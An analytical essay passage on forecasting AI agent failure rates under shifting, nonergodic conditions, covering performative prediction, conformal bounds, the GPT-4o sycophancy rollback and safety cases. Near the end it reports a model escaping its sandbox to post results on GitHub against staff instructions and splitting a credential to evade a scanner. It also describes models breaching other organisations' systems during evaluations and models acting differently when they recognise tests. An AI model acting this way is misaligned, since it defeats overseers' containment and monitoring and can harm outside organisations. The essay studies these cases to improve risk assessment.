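Repeating a whole task does let the new model's own mistakes accumulate. Zhao reports that Merlet Echavarría analysed METR's data and found that the task length at which four runs in a row all succeed half the time is about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50 per cent horizon. It would be four times shorter under a constant failure rate, and no shorter if each task always had the same result. Agents are therefore more consistent than Ord's model implies, though far from predictable. The researchers at Princeton University add that agents often cope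 well with technical faults, such as a service that stops responding, but may fail or act differently when an instruction is just reworded.

### Learning where some mistakes are final

Theorists of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, often assume that the environment is ergodic, usually meaning that the learner can get from any state to any other, so every mistake is recoverable. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2021) examined what happens without that assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They proved that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent guaranteed to eventually act almost as well as possible in any computable environment will, with probability 1, be destroyed or incapacitated.

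The guarantee itself creates the danger. An untried action might be the best one available, so the agent must keep testing such actions, and one of them may be a trap. Some arithmetic shows how slowly exploration would have to fade to be fatal. If the chance of stepping into a trap is 1/*t* in week *t*, starting from week 2, the chance of surviving to the end of week *n* is

½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × (*n* − 1)/*n* = 1/*n*,

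which shrinks to zero even though each week is safer than the last. If the weekly chance is 1/*t*², the agent has an even chance of surviving for ever. But an agent that explores so little may never find out which actions are good.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter suggest leaving exploration to a mentor. Their agent gives up on acting as well as possible and learns to do about as well as the mentor. It asks for help more often when it expects to learn more from the answer.

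Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, work out how often an agent needs to ask a mentor for help. They multiply the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, as in the 59 per cent calculation, and try to keep the product high. In general, an agent that doesn't keep asking in a fixed share of rounds will almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, and what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, the agent can ask less and less often and still do almost as well as the mentor.

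An agent has to recognise when it needs to ask for help. The Princeton researchers found that most current agents cannot tell the tasks they will complete correctly from those they will get wrong. Plaut, Zhu and Russell have the agent ask when a situation is unlike those it has already asked about, so it does not have to judge its own ability. This requires a measure of similarity that reflects danger, but for an agent paying invoices, a fraudulent request may look almost identical to a genuine one.

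## Deployments that change their own environment

A developer tests a safeguard, a program that blocks harmful requests, on a mix of attempts similar to those people are currently making. One kind of attempt makes up 1 per cent of the mix, and the safeguard misses half of these. At 10,000 attempts a day, the developer expects 50 such misses. After release, people find out what works, and that kind grows to 40 per cent of attempts. The safeguard still misses half of them, which at the same volume is 2,000 misses a day.

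The safeguard works as well as it did before, and the test measured it correctly. A test a thousand times larger would have given the same 0.5 per cent. The whole error comes from assuming that the mix would persist, when the release itself changed it. A war or a change of season would have shifted the mix even without a release. No sample from before the release could include people's response to it, which brings this case closer to Davidson's argument than any other failure of extrapolation.

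### Reflexivity

Soros (2014), in *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle*, starts from two propositions. The first, fallibility, is that people's overall view of a situation they take part in is always biased or inconsistent. The second, reflexivity, is that they change the situation by acting on that view. Thinking has a cognitive function, which is to understand the world, and a manipulative function, which is to change it. When both operate at once, the facts no longer provide an independent check on what people believe. For example, believing that it is raining can't make it rain, but saying "I love you" may affect the person who hears it, whose response may then change how the speaker feels.

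"This agent can safely pay invoices by itself" resembles the second statement more than the first. If a company believes it, the clerks stop checking the invoices, so mistakes they would have caught go through. The low rate of wrong payments that justified the belief dates from when the clerks were still checking.

In his reply to Kay for INET, Davidson treats reflexivity as equivalent to rejecting the ergodic axiom. He cites a 1997 letter to *The Economist* in which Soros objected that Samuelson's hypothesis does not allow people's thinking to interact with events. Davidson's example is the 2008 crash. When investors could no longer sell mortgage securities that banks had advertised as good as cash, they rushed to sell other assets too, causing the collapse they feared.

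The equivalence is too strong, because feedback can also steady a system. Commuters respond to one another every day when they avoid yesterday's traffic jam, yet the road may be jammed on a steady share of mornings for years. Soros writes that people's views influence events without determining them, and he accepts that statistics can deal with some human error, such as the mistakes that lead to road accidents. A forecaster needs to know how strong the feedback is, but Soros doesn't offer a way to measure it, and he concedes that nobody has analysed reflexive loops rigorously.

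### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas, whom Davidson counted among the defenders of the ergodic axiom, had made a related objection to economic forecasting in 1976. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, considers models of the form

next state = *F*(present state, policy, *b*, shock),

where *b* is a set of numbers that describe how people behave, such as how much of their income they spend. Economists estimated *b* from past data and then simulated a new policy with the same *b*. But people had chosen that behaviour while expecting the old policy to continue. If the government adopts a new rule, *b* will change as well, and the simulation will describe an economy that no longer exists.

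His best-known example concerns inflation. Sellers who can get a higher price don't know at first whether people want more of their goods or whether all prices are rising, so they produce more whenever inflation is higher than they expected. Suppose they expect 2 per cent, and each unexpected percentage point raises output by half a per cent. The records will show that output was 1 per cent higher in years with 4 per cent inflation. A government might then aim for 4 per cent every year. It would get the extra output only until sellers came to expect 4 per cent, but the higher inflation would remain. The relationship in the records was real, but it depended on surprise. If policy also made inflation more erratic, sellers would attribute more of any price rise to general inflation, so unexpected inflation would raise output less.

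Lucas thought forecasting could still work in the short term. Forecasters were already refitting their equations often and giving recent data more weight, which works well for the next few quarters if *b* drifts slowly. But he showed that a model can have small short-term errors even when uncertainty about a policy's long-run effects is unlimited. A good forecasting record under one policy is therefore no evidence that the model can predict the effects of another.

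A developer faces the same difficulty when it changes what an agent may do. Suppose an agent needs a person's approval for every payment, and the developer has accurately forecast its monthly failures for a year. That record would help very little in predicting the number of wrong payments after the developer removes the approval step, because customers wrote their instructions, and fraudsters chose their targets, while that step was in place.

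### Performative prediction

Perdomo and colleagues formulated the problem mathematically in 2020 and called it "performative prediction". Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024), in *Introduction to Performative Prediction*, contrast prediction in the social world with prediction in astronomy, which only describes regularities in nature. Davidson drew nearly the same contrast with his example of eclipses, but the theory of performative prediction also addresses how much predictions change what they predict.

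In performative prediction, the data distribution is a function *D*(*m*) of the deployed model *m*. Let Risk(*m*′, *D*(*m*)) be the average error that a model *m*′ would make on the data that arise when *m* is in use. A model *m*\* is a stable point if

*m*\* minimises Risk(*m*′, *D*(*m*\*)) over all models *m*′.

After the developer deploys *m*\* and people respond, the developer has no reason to change the model based on the new data. Developers might reach such a model by repeated retraining, in which they deploy a model, fit a new one to the resulting data and deploy that one.

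*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, restates Perdomo and colleagues' condition for this to work. It involves three quantities. The first, γ, is the least curvature of the error, or how steeply it must rise as the model moves away from its best setting. The second, β, limits how fast the slope of the error can change as the model or the data change. The third, ε, is the sensitivity of the environment, the furthest the distribution can move for each unit of change in the model. If

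ε < γ/β,

repeated retraining converges to a single stable point, and the remaining distance shrinks by at least a fixed proportion in every round.

Suppose the "model" is one number, *m*, the failure rate per 100,000 uses that a developer publishes for its agent. People give the agent riskier work when the published rate is lower, and we can suppose the actual rate is 30 − 0.5*m*. After clean tests the developer publishes 0, and the actual rate is 30. It then publishes 30, people become more careful, and the rate falls to 15. If the developer keeps publishing the latest rate, the next two are 22.5 and 18.75, and the rates converge to 20, the only figure that is still true after it is published. With squared error as the loss, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.5, so the condition holds.

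Now suppose people react three times as strongly, so that the actual rate is 50 − 1.5*m*. The stable point is still 20, but a developer who starts by publishing 22 will see rates of 17, 24.5, 13.25 and 30.1, with wider swings each time. A test before release would not distinguish this environment from the previous one.

With the weaker reaction, the release changes the environment but the long-run frequency is still predictable, so feedback doesn't always rule out forecasting. However, the long-run rate differs from both the rate in the tests and the rate just after release. To calculate it in advance, the developer would have to know how people respond to different published rates.

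As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out, convergence is not guaranteed if any of the theorem's three assumptions fails, and the error of a large neural network does not generally curve upwards everywhere, as the theorem requires. The theorem therefore does not directly cover language models. A developer also cannot measure ε with a benchmark, because finding out how the environment responds requires deploying different models.

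Reaching a stable point may not be desirable either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable point can be arbitrarily worse than the best model, and that retraining can even converge to the worst one. For example, suppose a bus company spends *m*²/2 to run *m* buses and earns *m* times the demand, which is 0.8*m* because fewer people rely on a smaller service. With ten buses, demand is 8 and the profit is 80 − 50 = 30. If demand stayed at 8, running eight buses would raise the profit to 32. But when the company cuts two buses, demand falls to 6.4 and profit to 19.2. If it keeps adjusting to the latest demand, it will approach zero buses and zero profit, although any other number of buses would have made money.

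By then the company's demand forecasts are nearly perfect. Similarly, a developer who keeps retraining a safeguard may end up with failure rates that are steady and easy to forecast but much higher than necessary.

The basic theory also leaves out memory. *D*(*m*) depends only on the model currently in use, so if a developer restores an old model, the old distribution returns. Later versions of the theory let the distribution depend on its own past as well as on the current model, which is necessary if people keep habits they formed with a withdrawn model.

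### Who adapts, and how

Users are the most visible source of such changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of even a year earlier. The post gives no figures, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users, so even a small change in habits affects many conversations. A benchmark that matched people's requests in early 2024 would have underweighted these conversations by 2025.

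Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, argue that such changes are normal. People rephrase, work around and repurpose AI systems, so a deployment is "a moving distribution of interactions". They do not measure how fast the distribution moves, but they describe a field study in which workers who used generative AI took on a wider range of tasks, and their work became more intense and fragmented. A test of the system on their old tasks would not have covered the work they added.

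Attackers learn which attempts succeed, so attempts recorded before a release may soon stop being typical.

A model can also respond to being tested. The model that Williams and colleagues asked could recognise nearly all conventional tests. If a model also behaved differently in tests, its measured failure rate could be far too low. Suppose a model fails 1 per cent of the time when it takes a situation to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99 per cent of test trials, its measured failure rate is 0.01 per cent. If it mistakes 5 per cent of real uses for tests, its failure rate in deployment is 0.95 per cent, 95 times as high. This error is already present on release day, so it is an error of representativeness. It could grow over time if published tests entered the training data of later models and made similar tests easier to recognise.

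Developers respond to tests as well. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, warn that relying too much on leaderboards leads to models that do well on the test at the expense of robustness in real use. They do not estimate the size of the effect. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent always fails six of the 300 tasks in a benchmark. If the developer trains the agent until it passes those six, the measured failure rate drops from 2 per cent to zero. Unless the training also fixes the underlying weaknesses, the agent will still fail about 2 per cent of similar tasks. The first score was a fair estimate, but the benchmark stopped providing one once the developer trained on it. The developer could get a fair estimate from 300 new tasks, but only until it started training on those too.

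### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Several of these responses occurred together in one release. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI said it flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had passed OpenAI's usual review. Offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI chose the favourable test results over the testers' impressions and released the update.

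The company completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Part of the explanation is how OpenAI trained the update. The company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change to the training had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that this one and others together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the company admitted giving too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to longer-term patterns in what users prefer.

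The A/B test also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on such a test, so the test could not provide an independent check. The 300-task benchmark has the same problem.

The case is weaker evidence that a release changes its environment. People's habits probably did not change much between Thursday and Sunday, and the company ran its A/B test on real users at the right time but measured the wrong thing. There was also a slower feedback loop, however. People's ratings of ChatGPT's replies had helped to train the update, and ratings of the update's replies could have helped to train the next one. If nobody had intervened, this kind of retraining might have settled on a model that users rated highly but that served them badly. People's growing use of ChatGPT for personal advice made matters worse, because flattery does more harm to someone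 deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

OpenAI then began adding sycophancy evaluations to its review process and committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B results look good. Benchmark frequencies from before and after April 2025 therefore come from different review processes, and a forecaster who combines them into one series should account for the change.

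### An evaluation that reached real systems

A system can affect people outside the company developing it while it is still being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations of several models under reduced safeguards when the models gained access to the internet and entered other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a research model kept for internal use. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

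Calculating a benchmark frequency assumes that each trial leaves the world unchanged. These trials did damage that neither the benchmark frequency nor a forecast of deployment risk would have included. The incident also changed the conditions for later trials. OpenAI announced changes to its security, monitoring and alignment work, so results from its evaluations before and after July 2026 are not exchangeable without further argument.

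### Is a release a crucial decision?

The idea of a crucial decision, one that changes the conditions for later decisions, is useful to a forecaster only with a threshold. For example, a release could count as crucial if it would change conditions enough to move the failure rate by more than the forecast's margin of error. Without a threshold, every release would count, as would trivial decisions, because they all change conditions slightly.

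To apply this, a developer can ask what would remain if it withdrew the model. Very little probably remained of the GPT-4o update. OpenAI restored the previous version within days and could prepare another update for much the same users. It had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since the model's launch. Each update in such a series is closer to a repeated decision, like a household's weekly shopping, than to one that lastingly changes its surroundings, like building a railway through a remote valley.

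A much more capable model would cause more lasting changes. If it could do most of an accountant's work and the developer withdrew it after six months, some firms would already have closed their accounts departments. Rival developers would have brought forward their own releases, and criminals would still have whatever they had learned or made with the model's help. Withdrawing the model would not restore the conditions in which the developer had tested it. The record of earlier releases would also be a poor guide to the risk, because no earlier model could have replaced those departments.

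Such a release is therefore probably crucial in Davidson's sense, though not in every respect. How often the model makes arithmetic errors on a given kind of spreadsheet need not depend on what rivals and criminals do, but the money companies lose through those errors depends on whether anybody still checks the spreadsheets.

A developer can make a release less crucial by starting with a few customers and keeping the ability to withdraw the model. It loses that ability if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), because anyone can keep a copy.

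### What might stay the same

Lucas answered his own critique by looking for regularities that do not depend on the policy. For example, suppose a household has $50,000 a year after tax and spends $45,000, or 90 per cent, and the government announces an extra tax of $4,000 for one year only. On Milton Friedman's theory, which Lucas uses, households spend according to the income they expect over the long run. One year's tax hardly changes that expectation, so the household will go on spending nearly $45,000, or about 98 per cent of the remaining $46,000. A forecaster who applied the old ratio would predict spending of only $41,400. The ratio rises because the household is still following the same rule, and someone who knows that rule can forecast the effect of a tax that the government has never tried.

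The safeguard at the start can be treated in the same way. The share of all attempts that got through rose from 0.5 to 20 per cent, but the safeguard missed half of that kind of attempt throughout. If *w*ₖ is the share of attempts of kind *k* and *m*ₖ is the chance that the safeguard misses one, then

overall miss rate = the sum of *w*ₖ × *m*ₖ over all kinds.

A developer who reported every *m*ₖ could have correctly forecast before release that if this kind grew to 40 per cent of attempts, its misses would come to 20 per cent of the total.

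It requires a different test, however, because one that copies today's mix has too few trials of the dangerous kind to give a precise forecast for a changed mix. Among 3,000 trials drawn from the original mix, only about 30 would be of that kind. Fifteen misses out of 30 are compatible with a miss rate of anywhere from 31 to 69 per cent, so the forecast for a 40 per cent share would range from about 12.5 to 27.5 per cent. If the developer devoted 1,500 of the trials to the dangerous kind, the range would narrow to between 19 and 21 per cent.

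Davidson's side has two good replies. First, the deeper regularity may also fail, because attempts of the same kind can become more skilful, and then *m*ₖ rises along with *w*ₖ. Second, the list of kinds may be incomplete, in which case the sum leaves out the attempts that matter most. Lucas adds that people's responses become predictable only when they and the forecaster share a view of what the new policy is, so policymakers who want to forecast the response of citizens "must take the latter into their confidence". A developer can meet this condition by announcing in advance that an agent will be able to pay invoices of up to $500 from March, but it is much harder to meet for a model whose abilities the developer is still discovering.

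Developers could test whether the regularities survive. Before a release, a developer could register the miss rate for each kind of attempt, then measure those rates again after the mix of attempts has changed. If they held while the overall rate rose fortyfold, conditional forecasts would have passed a severe test. To learn how a release changes the mix, the developer could fit a rule to earlier releases and use it to predict the shift after the next one. It could also give the new model to a random group of customers a month before the rest. Both groups would see the same news, so a difference in what they asked for would show the effect of the model itself. The comparison would understate that effect if the groups shared what they had learned.

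Accurate forecasts for a series of similar models would still not establish that the rates hold after a large jump in capability. The forecasts would have to stay accurate through at least one such jump, and the developer would have to publish the share of failures that fit no category on the original list. If those unlisted failures caused most of the harm, Davidson's objection would stand even if every rate on the list had held.

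## What can be guaranteed without assuming ergodicity

Under Davidson's axiom, a past sample either can represent the future or cannot. A developer can make the weaker assumption that use will shift by no more than a stated amount, then calculate the worst result such a shift could produce.

### Bounds for a limited shift

The total variation between two distributions, written δ, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs. If δ is 0.05, no kind of request, however anyone defines it, is more than five percentage points more common in deployment than in the tests. Let *p* again be the failure rate over the evaluation distribution and *q* the rate on release day. Then

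*q* ≤ *p* + δ.

In the worst case, 5 per cent of uses move from inputs on which the agent never fails to inputs on which it always fails. The 3,000 clean tests put *p* at no more than 0.001, so *q* could be as high as 0.051, or 51,000 failures a day at a million uses a day. Nearly all of that comes from δ, so even three million clean tests would lower the limit only to about 50,000.

Another bound uses ratios. If no input becomes more than *w* times as frequent in deployment as in the tests, then

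*q* ≤ *w* × *p*.

With *w* = 10, the failure rate is at most 0.01, or 10,000 failures a day. More testing does help here, because three million tests without a failure would lower the limit to ten a day. But the premise excludes new inputs, because any input that users type but that never occurs in the evaluation distribution has an infinite ratio.

The ratio bound is tighter than the total variation bound for the safeguard that met a growing kind of attack. That kind rose from 1 to 40 per cent of attempts, so δ was 0.39 and *w* was 40. The safeguard had missed 0.5 per cent of attempts in the tests, so the total variation bound allows a miss rate of up to 39.5 per cent and the ratio bound up to 20 per cent. The actual miss rate was 20 per cent, exactly the ratio bound, because all the misses came from the kind of attack that grew most.

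Both bounds assume that the agent behaves the same way on the same input in a test and in real use. If the agent can tell a test from real use, "being tested" is in effect part of the input, with a probability of 1 before release and 0 afterwards, so δ is 1 and neither bound is useful.

To guarantee no more than one failure in a million uses with the total variation bound, a developer would need δ to be below one in a million. Samples of ordinary size cannot confirm that δ is this small. Suppose one real use in a million is of a new kind on which the agent always fails. A comparison of the test inputs with 3,000 real ones has a 0.3 per cent chance of including any of the new kind. A better statistical test would hardly help, because with *n* real uses a shift of size δ can raise the chance of an alarm by at most *n*δ in any test. Three million real uses would probably include a case, but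 by then the agent would have failed about three times, which would make the comparison unnecessary.

Much larger shifts can also stay hidden if inputs rarely repeat. Suppose there are a trillion possible conversations, all equally likely in the tests, and deployment draws on only a randomly chosen half of them. Then δ is one half, but a sample of 3,000 from the tests would look like a sample of 3,000 from deployment, because neither would be likely to contain any conversation twice.

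The values of δ and *w* are therefore judgements, like the ergodic axiom, though a critic can at least dispute their size. Sometimes a developer can cap the ratio *w* instead of estimating it. If payments made up 1 per cent of the tests, software can keep *w* for payments as a class at 10 or below by refusing further payments once they reach 10 per cent of the day's uses. Fraudulent invoices could still become a larger share of those payments.

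### Prediction ranges for drifting data

Statisticians have worked out similar bounds for conformal prediction, which puts a margin of error around any model's forecasts. Suppose a model forecasts how many minutes a clerk will need to check each invoice that the agent has processed. The forecaster collects the model's past errors, finds the size that about 90 per cent of them do not exceed, and uses it as the margin for the next forecast. If the past invoices and the next one are exchangeable, the true time has at least a 90 per cent chance of falling within that margin of the forecast, however poor the model is.

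*Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, a survey from 2024, calls exchangeability unrealistic in many language applications. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove what remains without it. The forecaster gives each past observation *i* a weight, fixed in advance, and the weights are scaled so that, together with a share for the new observation, they add up to 1. If the observations are independent, the probability falls short of 90 per cent by at most

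2 × the sum of (weight of *i*) × (total variation between the distributions of *i* and of the next observation).

Suppose the distribution of invoices drifts steadily, so that data from *k* days ago are at a distance of 0.001 × *k* from today's. If the forecaster weights a year of data equally, the average age of the data is 183 days, and the guarantee drops from 90 to about 53 per cent. If each day instead gets nine tenths of the weight of the day after it, the weighted average age is ten days and the guarantee is 88 per cent. Favouring recent data reduces the effective sample size, which usually widens the margin, and if past data get no weight, only an infinite margin is safe.

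Barber and colleagues tested the approach on electricity use in Australia. Over a long stretch of the record, ordinary conformal ranges contained the true value far less often than their 90 per cent target, while the weighted ranges stayed close to it. They warn that the guarantee is "meaningless" if the distances are very large, so the forecaster needs some prior idea of how the data drift. If the drift is gradual, a qualitative idea is enough, because recent data are more trustworthy whatever the exact speed of the drift.

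A shortfall of two percentage points hardly matters for planning the clerks' day, but in the chance of a serious failure it amounts to 20,000 cases in a million uses. Bounds that add the shift to the error are therefore too coarse for rare harms, however good the data.

### Calibrated forecasts of any sequence

Some guarantees hold without any limit on the shift. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which the forecast was 30 per cent, and likewise for every other figure. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) asked whether a forecaster can be calibrated for an arbitrary sequence of events, and treated the problem as a game against Nature.

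No deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated on every sequence of outcomes. An adversary who knows the rule can send rain whenever the forecast is below 50 per cent and sunshine otherwise, so that every day with a forecast of 40 per cent is wet and every day with a forecast of 60 per cent is dry. The forecaster can prevent this by choosing at random between neighbouring figures, such as 49 and 51 per cent, so that the adversary cannot react to the one actually used. If the probability of choosing each figure is set correctly from past errors, the forecasts become calibrated in the long run on every sequence.

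This includes sequences in which the running share of ones never settles, such as the doubling blocks of zeros and ones. Past outcomes still help predict that sequence, even though their overall frequency does not. A forecaster who predicts that each outcome will match the last is wrong only nine times in the first 1,023 outcomes.

However, calibration is a weak requirement. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasts for a place where it rains every other day. One gives 100 per cent and 0 per cent on alternate days, and the other gives 50 per cent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps you decide when to carry an umbrella. Similarly, a forecast that gives every use of an agent a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure could be calibrated even if the agent fails only when it handles payments above a million dollars.

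The guarantee also takes effect slowly. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that the general rate at which calibration error shrinks, 1/√*T* after *T* outcomes, is the best possible against an adversary who sees everything except the forecaster's random choices. Ignoring constants, a million outcomes reduce the error to about one in 1,000. Reducing it to one in a million would take a trillion outcomes, or about 2,700 years at a million uses a day.

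Publishing the forecast can remove even this protection, because the random choice helps only if it stays hidden until the outcome is settled. The guarantee therefore does not cover the performative case, in which people read a failure rate and then decide how to use the agent.

### Correcting after every error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, give up the aim of stating a correct probability and control the share of errors directly. Their method makes a conformal range wider after each miss and slightly narrower after each success. Let α be the share of misses the forecaster is willing to accept, α*ₜ* the share the method aims for at step *t*, and errₜ 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The rule is

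α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ sets the size of the correction. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the aim by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so the two balance when one forecast in ten misses. Over *T* forecasts, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γ*T*),

which is 181/*T* if the aim also starts at 0.1. After 1,000 forecasts the share is within 18 percentage points of the target, and after 100,000 it is within 0.2.

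The bound holds for every process, ergodic or not, because α*ₜ* can never go far below 0 or above 1. If it falls below 0, the method gives a range that contains every possible value. That range cannot miss, so α*ₜ* starts to rise again. The number of misses can therefore never far exceed the target.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on stock market volatility. They show results for four of 12 stocks, chosen because a fixed method clearly failed on them. During the 2008 crisis, the fixed method's ranges failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, while the adaptive ranges' coverage stayed close to the 90 per cent target. But they averaged coverage over windows of about two years, so five misses in one week would lower the average by only one percentage point.

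A developer could apply the same rule to an agent that pays invoices. Suppose software gives every invoice a risk score between 0 and 1, and the agent pays alone only if the score is below a limit. Otherwise a clerk decides. The limit starts at 0.5, drops by almost 0.05 after each wrong payment, and creeps up by 0.00005 after every other invoice. If it falls below zero, every invoice goes to a clerk and the agent can do no further harm until the limit recovers. For *T* invoices, the algebra then guarantees at most

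*T*/1,000 + 11

wrong payments by the agent, or 111 in 100,000 invoices. This would be true even if the risk scores were worthless and the fraudsters knew the rule, although the clerks might then end up doing most of the work.

This result contradicts part of Davidson's case, his claim that past frequencies are no reliable guide in a nonergodic system. Here a record of past errors limits the future average error in any system, without anyone estimating a probability. The limit holds because the developer keeps acting on the record, whereas Davidson's forecaster only projects it.

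But the limit applies only to the number of wrong payments, so one of the 111 could be for $50 million, and eleven could come in a row on the first morning. The rule also depends on the company finding out promptly whether each payment was right. If the company handles 1,000 invoices a day and takes a month to discover fraud, the agent could make 30,000 bad payments before the first correction. And because the rule adjusts only after an error, it doesn't protect against a first error that leads to an absorbing state, such as bankruptcy.

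### Reliability under changed use

Engineers who assess protection systems, such as the software that shuts down a reactor, have long had to consider whether a test result still applies when the system's use changes. They call the mix of demands on a system its operational profile. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate how confident one can be in a system whose test profile differs from its operational profile.

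For a clean record, a simple version of the calculation shows what is at stake. Divide the demands into classes, and let *n*ₖ be the number of clean tests in class *k* and *s*ₖ the share of real demands in that class. The 95 per cent upper limit on the overall failure rate is then approximately

3 × the largest value of *s*ₖ/*n*ₖ.

Suppose 2,700 of the agent's 3,000 clean tests involved emails and 300 involved payments. If real use has the same proportions, the limit is still one in 1,000. If payments grow to 40 per cent of use, the limit rises to four in 1,000, because only 300 tests cover that 40 per cent. If the developer had run 1,500 clean tests of each class, the limit would be at most two in 1,000 for any mix. That is somewhat weaker than the original limit if the mix stays the same, but it requires no forecast of the mix.

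Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, had reached a similar conclusion from inside the program. He starts from a theory about the faults that remain after testing. If a fault causes a failure with probability λ per test, it escapes *T* tests with a probability of about e^(−λ*T*), so the failure rate to expect from it is λe^(−λ*T*). This is greatest when λ = 1/*T*, where it equals 1/(e*T*). With *N* faults, the expected failure rate is therefore at most

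*N*/(e*T*).

With ten faults and 3,000 tests, the bound is about 1.2 failures per 1,000 demands. Bishop then rescales it according to how much more often each segment of the code runs under the new profile. In some cases he can also derive a maximum failure rate that holds for any change of profile.

The theory suits a program in which each fault has a location. A language model passes every request through the same network, with no separate code for invoices and emails, and nobody knows how to count its faults. The calculation by classes applies better to language models, although Davidson's side could raise the same two objections to it as to forecasts by kind of attack.

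Engineers have also relaxed the assumption that tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets an assessor assign a probability to the assumption being false, and derives conservative limits that account for this doubt when a system has passed all its tests. The assessor still has to choose that probability, and 3,000 tests without a failure provide little evidence about what it should be.

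### Arguments from mechanism

Some limits on harm do not depend on frequencies. If the bank refuses any payment that would take the agent's daily total above $10,000, the agent can lose at most $3.65 million in a year through payments. This limit holds whether or not the process is ergodic, and whether the agent is careless, deceived or malicious. It follows from how the payment system works, so it is closer to the astronomers' knowledge of eclipses than to a failure count.

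Developers are starting to organise such reasoning into safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. Developers can argue from inability, claiming that the system could not cause a given harm even if it tried, or from containment, claiming that it cannot reach anything it could damage. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how developers might argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

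A written safety case makes its assumptions about the future easier to find. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers an AI system that developers have trained through debате to be honest. The argument depends on four claims: that the system has become good at debating, that good debaters are mostly honest, that the system will not become much less honest during deployment, and that the deployment can tolerate some errors. The third claim assumes that honesty will persist, which the developers would support by continuing to train the system after release. The fourth excludes work in which one mistake would be irrecoverable. A benchmark score relies on much the same assumptions but does not list them.

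Arguments from mechanism can fail too, and they often rest on unstated frequencies. OpenAI describes an example in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). An experimental model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in few steps. Staff told it to report its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in, then found one and posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up instead. A developer who trusted the sandbox because no model had escaped from it would have been extrapolating from less persistent models.

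The same model also got past a scanner that looked for passwords and similar credentials. It split a credential into two fragments and rejoined them while the program was running, so the scanner never encountered the complete credential. Inability and containment depend on both the barrier and what the model can do, so an argument that was sound for one model can fail for the next.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes guidelines that would require developers to document risks in a structured way before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not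 deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes.

Their main safeguards are training against misbehaviour, containment and live monitoring. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines, adds that someone from another team must look for holes in the case and write a dissent, and that any senior reviewer can veto the run. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, the developer must be ready to pause every run that depends on the case. This last rule gives the case an advantage over a benchmark frequency, which has no stated condition that would make it out of date.

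The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that they tend to enumerate risks, which is a version of Davidson's complaint about incomplete lists. He also wants developers to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This makes sense on statistical grounds alone, since attempts are more common than successes and a developer could notice a rising rate before any attempt succeeded.

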